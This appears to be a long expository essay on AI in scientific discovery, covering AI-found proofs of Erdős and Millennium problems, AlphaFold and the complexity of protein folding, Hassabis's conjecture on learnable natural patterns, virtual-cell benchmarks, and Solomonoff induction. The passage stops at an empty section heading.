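In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a famous 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 such pairs. Shrinking the spacing to 1/5 raises the number to 268, partly because two points separated by 3 steps across and 4 steps up are now one unit apart (3² + 4² = 5²). Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the best grids, so that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*.

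The disproof concerns arbitrarily large *n*, so nobody can check it by counting pairs in one picture. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the proof takes 18 pages, while a later translation into the proof assistant Lean takes 1.2 million lines. The translation is so long mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. Checking a formal proof takes little effort, but producing one can be a large project.

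Adamczewski and Bloom call the solution of this and two other well-studied Erdős problems a watershed. But the AI companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how many problems they tried or what the attempts cost. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that labs announce their successes but not their failures.

### Sixty-eight problems at a fixed price

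FrontierMath Erdős is an attempt to measure how often AI models can settle open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 conjectures that seemed hardest and most interesting from those still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

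A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At this rate, a solution costs roughly $10,000, including failed attempts. Astra's failed attempts in fact cost $545 to $572 each, because the researchers had calculated its spending using another model's lower prices. They did not count a third solution, which cost $405.

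They also ran further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
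| 126 | Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. This includes 172 completed but unsuccessful attempts on 56 other conjectures.

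Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem that Erdős posed. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, all subsets have different sums, and the same is true of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers can be, and conjectured that it is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The best earlier construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily close to zero for suitable large *n*, though its proof does not show how large *n* has to be.

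We learn little about the other conjectures from the failed attempts, because a short proof may still exist when Astra runs out of money. By contrast, if the machine in Gödel's letter found no proof of length *n*, we would know that no proof of that length exists.

The status of the problems has also changed since August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, by people or AI. Many of the solutions come from a large OpenAI release earlier that month.

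### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model produced them in an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Most results came from a fixed procedure that used, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

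The 18% obtained by dividing 722 by 4,000 is not a success rate. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and a family can contain several proofs of one theorem as well as its consequences. Some results are only partial solutions. Even 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, counts claims that nobody has checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%.

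OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and that only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also told Scientific American that outsiders should treat the claim that a single agent produced most papers from a single prompt as unverified until they can use the model.

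OpenAI had published ten other results on 1 August, all with Lean proofs. OpenAI estimates in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of tokens. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how much it had spent on problems it did not solve.

Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes how Bloom corrected him. The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions, and Bloom's website had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers.

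### Navier–Stokes and other Millennium Prize problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen in a fluid that starts at rest if a smooth outside force drives it. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI claims the proof settles the two that allow such a force.

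This search was far more expensive than Epoch AI's. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. The Lean proof took another 17 hours. OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open Millennium problems and claims to have solved one.

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but someone still has to check that this statement is the actual problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times.

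Other claims followed, including OpenAI's announcement in October of a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half is the mass gap. On 10 November, five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the Lean code matches the problem, but said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

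On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of every file, which also used a second, independently written checking program and found no errors.

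This was the position in early December 2026:

| Result | Formal check in Lean | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Complete | Adamczewski and Bloom count it as solved |
| Five Erdős conjectures solved by Astra | Complete | Bloom has written informal explanations |
| OpenAI's ten results of August | Complete | No peer review when OpenAI announced them |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Scattered; 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
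| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Complete, but differs from the paper | Hansen's team expects the Lean proof to stand |
| Yang–Mills existence, without the mass gap | Complete | Five physicists confirmed the statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | Complete | Several groups confirmed the statement and the proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | A numerical certificate is missing | None reported by late November |

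The last row refers to a 79-page paper that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted on the same day as the Riemann proof.

### Better guidance, or problems within range?

These results may mean that AI systems have become much better at guiding the search. A blind search could not get through a single line of a proof, yet Astra settled a conjecture from 1931 for $405. Only the newest model solved anything in Epoch AI's first test, and two months later the number of solved problems had reached 17. Bloom had chosen the problems beforehand, and mathematicians had already given most of them a lot of attention, so the successes were not easy cases picked afterward.

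Another reading is that known methods could already solve these problems, but nobody had tried the right combination. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to familiar techniques. They also describe a separate run in which a proof-search agent tried 353 formal statements and settled nine, which fully resolved only about four problems. In another test, First Proof, mathematicians set ten problems that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. At least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of them.

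The Yang–Mills result fits this second reading well. It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. For Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

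The two readings are compatible, because good guidance may consist largely of knowing which methods to combine. Such knowledge shortens the search, much as prior knowledge shortens a universal search. Future discoveries depend on how far a solution can be from existing work before the search becomes impractical again.

That distance seems to be growing, but it is hard to measure. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change that everyone had missed, and that experts may need a long time to tell whether an idea is new. The Riemann hypothesis would be the best test, since generations of mathematicians have failed to prove it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, while Claude supplied key steps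 that he has not yet mastered. Until people understand those steps, nobody can say how new they are. Witten thinks the mass gap has no starting point like Balaban's and guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". An early AI proof would be strong evidence for the first reading.

### Choosing problems and building theories

Everything so far concerns problems that someone had already stated. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that in his own research, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has similarly distinguished solving problems from building theories, and Dos Santos and colleagues cite this distinction in their Busy Beaver study as a reason to have AI look for new structure.

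Proposing good definitions and questions might be harder to automate than proving theorems. A program can check a proof, but it cannot check the value of a definition or question, which depends on what mathematicians do with it over years. A lab could train a model to imitate their judgement, but the model could then learn to produce definitions and questions that score well without being useful.

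Choosing the right question can also be the main obstacle when existing models are already able to find the proof. After OpenAI published its ten results in August, users got two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove one of them, the existence of non-sofic groups. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, on the blog thezvi, concludes that it is often enough to ask the right question and let the model work.

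Machines may still be able to choose questions. Some of the problems in OpenAI's October release are so specialised, or run so strongly against expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than anyone at the company, came up with them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, a model can already produce questions that it can answer, though it is too early to tell whether other mathematicians will find them worth asking.

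Theory-building also depends on people, or other systems, being able to use what has been proved. A result can be correct and formally checked while mathematicians still don't know how to apply its method to the next problem. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. His draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove, although Lean has checked the whole argument. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's October manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

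## Protein structure: a hard problem made tractable by data

Checking a predicted protein structure requires measuring the real protein, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. A protein is a chain of amino acids of twenty kinds, usually a few hundred long. In the cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The amino acid sequence is easy to read from a gene, but the shape is much harder to find. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, writes that laboratory work on a single protein can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Biologists tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence alone. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this in a blind test, and most of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

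### Levinthal's paradox

In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated how many shapes a chain of 150 amino acids could take. Such a chain can rotate around about 300 bonds. If each bond had ten possible positions, there would be 10^300 shapes. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) gives the same figure for a typical protein. A molecule that tried 10^13 shapes per second would need 10^287 seconds to try them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Levinthal's paradox is that many proteins nevertheless fold within milliseconds.

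A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. A hundred numbers have about 10^158 possible orders, but a computer can sort them with fewer than 600 comparisons because each comparison rules out many orders. Similarly, partly correct shapes of a protein usually have less energy than unfolded ones, so the protein does not try shapes at random as it folds, because the forces between its amino acids pull the chain towards the right shape.

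### Proofs that folding is NP-hard

Complexity theory gave a stronger reason for pessimism. Biologists generally assume that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, by Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues, proved that finding this shape is NP-complete even in a drastically simplified model. The model treats a protein as a string of 0s and 1s on a square grid, where the 1s stand for amino acids that avoid water. A folding scores one point for each pair of 1s that are adjacent on the grid but not in the string, and the best folding has the highest score. For example, 1001 scores 0 as a straight line and 1 when bent into a square, because its two ends are then adjacent.

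The proof starts from the known NP-complete problem of deciding whether a walk through a network can visit each of its *n* points exactly once. It turns each point into a batch of identical strings that contain a codeword for that point. The codewords of two linked points differ in 7*n*/2 places, and those of unlinked points in 4*n*. The best folding packs the strings side by side into a solid block and loses score wherever neighbouring codewords differ. Each string contains its codeword twice, so a packing that follows a complete walk has 7*n*(*n* − 1) mismatches, and each step between unlinked points adds *n* more. A method that always found the best packing could therefore be used to decide whether such a walk exists. Finally, the proof joins all the strings into one.

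These strings are far longer than proteins. For a network of ten points, the construction uses 1.8 × 10^16 strings, each more than 10^16 symbols long, whereas titin, the largest human protein, has about 35,000 amino acids. Much shorter hard strings may exist, but the proof does not provide any.

### Why natural proteins are easier

*Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* pointed out in the 1990s that NP-completeness is a form of worst-case hardness. Evolution did not produce worst cases. Aaronson, in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, thinks it likely that proteins evolved specifically not to have local optima, shapes in which a chain gets stuck because every small movement would raise its energy. An organism whose proteins folded unpredictably would be at a disadvantage, although some proteins do fold this way, such as the prions that cause mad cow disease.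 Random sequences of amino acids generally do not settle into one folded shape, according to *Computational complexity of the landscape I*. Aaronson sees no reason why a protein built to encode a hard logical formula should fold quickly or reliably.

Aaronson also tested a similar claim about soap. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard, but according to computer science folklore, soap films solve this problem when someone dips two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water. When Aaronson tried this with three or four pegs, the films usually formed the shortest network, but not always, and the same pegs could produce different networks on different attempts. Physical systems get stuck in local optima. Proteins are an exception because organisms whose proteins folded badly tended to die out.

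A second reason the hardness proofs did not stop AlphaFold is that they concern algorithms that receive an energy formula and must find the lowest-energy shape for every possible sequence. A program that predicts structures can use any regularities that connect the sequences of natural proteins with their measured structures, without having to minimise energy or search through shapes.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

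The most important regularity comes from evolution. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein and attract each other because the first has a positive charge and the second a negative one. A mutation that makes the first negative would weaken the protein, unless another mutation makes the second positive. In related proteins from thousands of species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, even if they are far apart in the chain. For years before AlphaFold, biologists had used such correlations to predict which amino acids touch.

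The system first searches databases for protein sequences related to its input and aligns them so that corresponding positions share a column. It can also use known structures of similar proteins as templates, though it often does well without them.

The next part of the system, a neural network called the Evoformer, works on two tables: the aligned sequences and the pair representation. The pair representation has an entry for every pair of positions, so a chain of 200 amino acids has 40,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to encode how the two amino acids lie relative to each other. In 48 successive blocks, the network uses correlations in the alignment to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to guide which parts of the alignment it compares. It also updates each pair using the pairs that its two positions form with a third. For example, if A is 5 ångströms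 from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom.) The network has to learn this kind of consistency, but its design makes that easier.

The structure module converts the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body that can move and rotate freely, starts with all of them at the same point, and shifts them into place over eight rounds. It then sets the angles of the side chains. The system feeds the result back into the network, normally three times, and gives a confidence score for each position.

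Hassabis describes both AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as searches guided by a learned model. The description fits AlphaGo better, because AlphaGo examines many possible continuations of a game. AlphaFold 2 refines a single structure, and how much computation it needs depends on the length of the chain and the alignment, not on the number of possible shapes.

### The experiments behind the training data

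AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. To add one, researchers typically had to purify a protein, crystallize it and measure how the crystals scattered X-rays. Later they also used electron microscopes, which do not require crystals. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis puts the number of available structures at about 150,000, gathered over thirty to forty years, and calls this "just about enough data". In his Nobel lecture, he gives about 170,000, the size of the archive in 2020. The published version of AlphaFold 2 was trained only on structures released by April 2018.

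The archive's American managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so replacing 150,000 would cost about $15 billion. By comparison, training the final network took about eleven days on 128 of Google's TPU v3 cores. The training also used about 350,000 sequences of unknown structure, paired with the most confident predictions from an earlier version of the network.

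These data were necessary but not enough on their own. Every research group had access to the archive, and the first AlphaFold, which won the same blind test in 2018, was too inaccurate to be useful to most biologists. Between 2018 and 2020, the method changed far more than the data. But the new method would have been little use in 1990, when the archive held only a few hundred structures.

CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994, provided a way to verify predictions. Its organisers collect newly measured protein structures and ask research groups to predict them before publication. Groups cannot do well by memorising the answers, and they learn within two years if an idea has failed.

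### Accuracy and failures

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports that the backbone of the median prediction at CASP in 2020 was off by 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. According to Hassabis, predictions become useful to experimentalists when the error falls to one ångström. DeepMind later released predictions for over 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins.

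Most of these predictions have never been checked against an experiment. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared high-confidence AlphaFold predictions with measured structures and found a median difference of 1.0 ångström, compared with 0.6 ångström between two measurements of the same protein in different crystals. Some parts predicted with very high confidence were badly wrong, so they recommend treating predictions as hypotheses.

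The failures mostly occur where the training data or the alignment contain little relevant information.

Prediction accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences. This affects proteins found in only a few species and the parts of antibodies that the immune system varies too quickly for useful correlations to build up.

Hassabis describes AlphaFold 2's output as a static snapshot, but many proteins work by changing shape. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on 98 proteins that each have two different folds. In 94% of the predictions, it found one fold and missed the other. Other proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, predicts a range of shapes for each protein. Because the archive contains mostly static structures, its developers had to train it on over 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular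 motion, a very large amount for such simulations.

Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, but it hardly changes the alignment of related sequences that AlphaFold 2 uses, so AlphaFold 2 tends to predict the normal structure. Buel and Walters (2022) found this for three mutations known to disrupt folding. DeepMind built a separate system, AlphaMissense, to predict which mutations cause disease. It combines structural information with evidence of how well evolution has preserved each position.

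AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Kohli still lists protein movement and function as open questions.

### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis generalized from AlphaFold's success and conjectured that a classical learning algorithm (one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer) can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature".

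Hassabis's main reason is that natural systems have survived some process of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest" in a 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Evolution shapes proteins, weathering shapes mountains, and only planets in stable orbits remain. He infers that such systems have structure that a neural network could learn.

This is convincing for proteins, since an organism suffers if its proteins fold unreliably, but less convincing for mountains. Boulders left by a glacier can stay in place for ten thousand years without any pattern in where they lie, so the stability of a thing doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted it from something simpler.

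The other reason is what Hassabis calls "pre-compute". Training a network takes a huge amount of computation, but only once. The trained network can then narrow down the possibilities for each new protein within seconds. He suggests that complexity theorists do not normally consider this and that it may have implications for P versus NP. He told Manyika, though, that he suspects P does not equal NP.

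Complexity theorists have studied how much computation done in advance can help. Suppose someone could spend unlimited time preparing a polynomial-size file for each input length *n*, then use it to solve every instance of that length in polynomial time. A trained network is a file of this kind. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if this worked for an NP-complete problem, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which Aaronson considers almost as implausible as P = NP. Heavy computation beforehand therefore cannot explain AlphaFold's success by itself, and the proteins it is given must also be easier than the worst case.

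Hassabis is more cautious about which problems suit current methods. He looks for three conditions:

1. The problem can be described as a search through an enormous number of combinations.
2. There is enough data to learn a model of that space, or an accurate simulator to generate more.
3. There is a clear objective to maximise or minimise, such as winning a game or reducing a molecule's energy.

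The conjecture is about which patterns can be learned in principle from suitable data, while the conditions describe when a team has what it needs to learn them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A well-known theorem, proved by David Wolpert in 1996, shows that when averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, every learning algorithm does equally well on inputs it has not seen, and none does better than guessing. This seems to rule out any general method of learning. For example, suppose that each of the eight 3-bit strings has a label, 0 or 1, and a learner has seen six of them with their labels. The remaining two could be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average across these four possibilities.

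The theorem matters little in science because the functions found in nature are not a random sample of all possible functions. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to label the 20-bit strings. Fewer than 2^1,000 of them have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, so the theorem averages almost entirely over labellings with no pattern.

If the learner can assume that the answer belongs to a limited set *H* of hypotheses, it needs surprisingly few examples. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains a theorem by Leslie Valiant. With

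*m* = (1/ε) · ln(|*H*|/δ)

random examples, any hypothesis in *H* that fits them all will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases. For 90% accuracy with 99% confidence, a set of 2^1,000 hypotheses requires about 7,000 examples. If *H* contains all labellings of the 20-bit strings, the formula gives 7.3 million, seven times as many as there are strings.

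The learner's assumptions must also suit the problem. AlphaFold's designers built in assumptions about geometry and evolutionary history that would be useless for predicting share prices. Hassabis acknowledged to Manyika that no practical system can be the best at every task.

### Ciphers and quantum computers

A simple rule can be impossible to learn in practice, even with enough data, because the search takes too much computation. A cipher with a 256-bit key is a short program, and by Valiant's formula about 1,800 examples contain enough information to predict its output with 90% accuracy. But finding a hypothesis that fits those examples would amount to breaking the cipher, which no efficient algorithm can do if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

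A chip that runs a cipher is a physical object, so it is a counterexample to the conjecture read literally. Hassabis makes an exception for man-made and abstract problems such as factoring large numbers, where there may be no pattern to learn. He also thinks chaotic systems could be difficult. These exceptions make the conjecture more plausible, but it then covers fewer cases. If "natural" comes to mean "has structure that a network can learn", the conjecture is true by definition.

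Quantum computers are a more serious problem because they exploit ordinary physics. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows a classical method that can. If large quantum computers are possible and factoring is hard for classical ones, some physical processes produce results that no classical algorithm can efficiently reproduce. Hassabis has acknowledged that quantum computing experts would raise this objection. He told Manyika that he doubts our current understanding of quantum systems is the whole story and hopes for a simpler description that classical computers could handle, though there is no experimental evidence for one so far.

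One mathematical result does support part of his view. In *Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (2022), Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that a classical algorithm can efficiently predict certain properties of a gapped material after learning from measurements of other materials in the same phase. Under widely accepted assumptions, no classical algorithm can guarantee this without the measurements. Data can therefore make a problem tractable when computation alone cannot, but someone must first measure real quantum systems.

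### Problems without a simulator or a goal

Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, objects to Hassabis's remark that nobody has yet found anything non-computable in the universe. He argues that the word "computable" obscures two difficulties. First, AlphaGo could test an unusual move in simulated games, but nobody can simulate whether an audience will laugh at a new joke or whether a line of research will prove valuable in twenty years. Second, AlphaGo did not have to decide whether Go was worth playing, whereas Katalin Karikó chose to work on messenger RNA for decades while her university demoted her and funders rejected her applications. Walczak thinks search and simulation cannot replace the judgement behind such a choice.

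Walczak concedes that Hassabis was making a claim about physics, and Walczak's own examples do not refute it. A joke gives us no reason to think the audience's reaction is uncomputable. We lack a simulator for such reactions and an agreed measure of success, both of which Hassabis includes in his conditions. Walczak is right that calling a problem computable does not supply either. But he gives no evidence for his further claim that people have a mechanism no machine can copy. Karikó could not simulate the future either, and many scientists who showed the same persistence were wrong.

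### Virtual cells

For over twenty years, Hassabis has wanted to build a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for biologists to do most of their exploring on a computer and use the laboratory mainly to confirm results. A modest first step is to predict how switching a gene on or off changes a cell's gene activity. Cells are products of evolution, so the conjecture implies that this should be learnable, but the problem meets Hassabis's conditions much less well than protein structure does.

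| Problem | Possibilities | Data or simulator | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10^170 positions | The rules, which simulate any game exactly | Win |
| Protein structure | 10^300 shapes | About 150,000 structures and a vast number of related sequences | Match the measured positions of the atoms |
| Effects of changing two genes | 200 million pairs of human genes, in every type of cell | A small fraction of the pairs, in a few types of cell | Match the measured activity of thousands of genes, with no agreed way to score it |

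In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five were foundation models, already trained on data from large numbers of cells. The main test used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the remaining pairs.

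The crude method added up the two separate effects. If switching on gene A raises the logarithm of a third gene's activity by 1, and switching on gene B lowers it by 0.4, the method predicts a rise of 0.6 when both are switched on. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep-learning model made larger errors. Because it only adds effects, it can never predict that two genes will reinforce or block each other, which is what biologists most want to know. But the deep-learning models were no better at finding these interactions than a method that always predicts no change.

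The researchers also tested predictions for single genes absent from the training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average of all the effects seen in training. The linear model improved when it was given results from switching off genes in a different type of cell. Information learned from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This suggests that there is too little data from experiments that change genes, and that observing more cells will not make up for it.

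This shortage is easy to miss when a dataset contains many cells. Tahoe-100M, a dataset released in 2025, covers 100 million cells, but they come from about 1,100 drug treatments in 50 cancer cell lines. Measuring thousands of cells under the same treatment gives a more precise estimate of that treatment's effect, but doesn't show what a different treatment would do. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a change.

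Later work has been more favourable to the models. Adduri and colleagues (2025) at the Arc Institute trained a model called State on data from over 100 million treated cells. On large datasets, it was at least 30% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different treatments. Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scores are misleading. Most genes barely respond to any given change, so a method that always predicts the average makes small errors while revealing nothing about the particular gene. They found that deep-learning models often beat such baselines on scores that give more weight to the genes that do respond. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole and colleagues, 2026) compares over 600 models and finds that some foundation models still fail to beat simple methods, but others clearly improve on them and, with enough data,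 approach the best possible score.

Protein researchers gained a lot from having a clear target, because a prediction that scores well at CASP resembles the real protein. The Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, which was modelled on CASP, led to a dispute about scoring. Contestants received data on 150 genes that biologists had switched off in human stem cells, and had to predict the effects of switching off others. Some found that they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions in ways that had nothing to do with biology.

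Poor results so far do not refute the conjecture, because it does not specify how much data a learner may need. A test of protein prediction in 1990 would have looked just as discouraging. More experiments will probably help, and several organisations are paying for them. But switching off a gene can kill one type of cell and leave another unharmed, whereas a protein usually has much the same structure wherever someone measures it, so each entry in the protein archive remained useful for decades. Valiant's guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the training examples, and biologists do not yet know how many types of cell they would have to test before they could trust a model on a new one.

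## Relativity from old texts: how far reasoning can go without new observations

Biologists who model cells are short of data, but Albert Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915 using only observations that were already in print. His theory describes gravity as a curvature of space and time rather than a force. An AI system might be able to make a similar discovery from old texts, and some people think a sufficiently intelligent one would need far less data.

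### Three frames of a falling apple

In a well-known passage of his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, claimed that a superintelligence watching the world through a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He added that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He allowed that the superintelligence might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

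An observer must see an object in at least three positions to tell that it is accelerating. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued that three video frames are compatible with an unlimited number of possible universes and so cannot show which one we live in. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, takes the objection further. It says, for example, that the changing pattern on an apple reveals a three-dimensional world only to someone who already knows how light interacts with objects.

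Yudkowsky's claim was about inventing a hypothesis, while these replies are mostly about having evidence for one. A mathematical model of learning makes this difference precise.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff defined an ideal learner that starts with no observations of the world. It weights programs by length, as Levin search does, but uses them to make predictions:

1. Consider every program that could be producing the observations, and give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ.
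2. After each observation, discard the programs that predicted something else.
3. To predict the next observation, let the remaining programs vote according to their weights.

Suppose the observations so far are 01010101. One program that fits them repeats 01 forever, and another prints 01 four times and then only 1s. If the second program is 10 bits longer, it has about a thousandth of the first's weight, so the learner assigns a high probability to 0 as the next bit.

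Solomonoff proved that this learner predicts well in a simple world. If a program of *K* bits generates the observations, the expected squared errors of all the learner's predictions add up to at most about 0.35*K*, however many predictions it makes. For a law that fits into 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 350. This result is probably the best mathematical support for Yudkowsky's optimism.

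But no computer can run the method, because the halting problem prevents it from identifying all the programs that never print their next symbol. An approximation that tried programs blindly would be as slow as universal search. The program it had to find would also be long, because predicting a video requires describing the light, the apple and the camera as well as gravity.

The weights also depend on whether the programming language has built-in commands for curved geometry. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* similarly argues that the built-in assumptions of any learner that seems to skip steps are a form of knowledge and must have come from somewhere. The essay goes too far when it calls a superintelligence without prior knowledge a mathematical impossibility, because Solomonoff's definition comes close to describing one, although it is impossible to build.

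Every program is on Solomonoff's list before the first frame arrives. General relativity is therefore already a hypothesis, along with every wrong theory that a program can express. Evidence changes the weights. If the program for general relativity is *k* bits longer than the one for Newton's theory, then

weight of relativity / weight of Newton = 2^−*k* · P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton).

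With *k* = 100, general relativity starts with about 10^−30 times the weight given to Newton's theory. If the two theories predict the same frames, the last fraction is 1, and a million more such videos would not change the odds.

Yudkowsky presumably had in mind a much shorter list of theories under serious consideration. A superintelligence might well include general relativity because it found the geometry elegant. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s without relying on observations of falling objects. In that case, though, the idea would come from mathematics, and the video would contribute very little.

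### What the video can show

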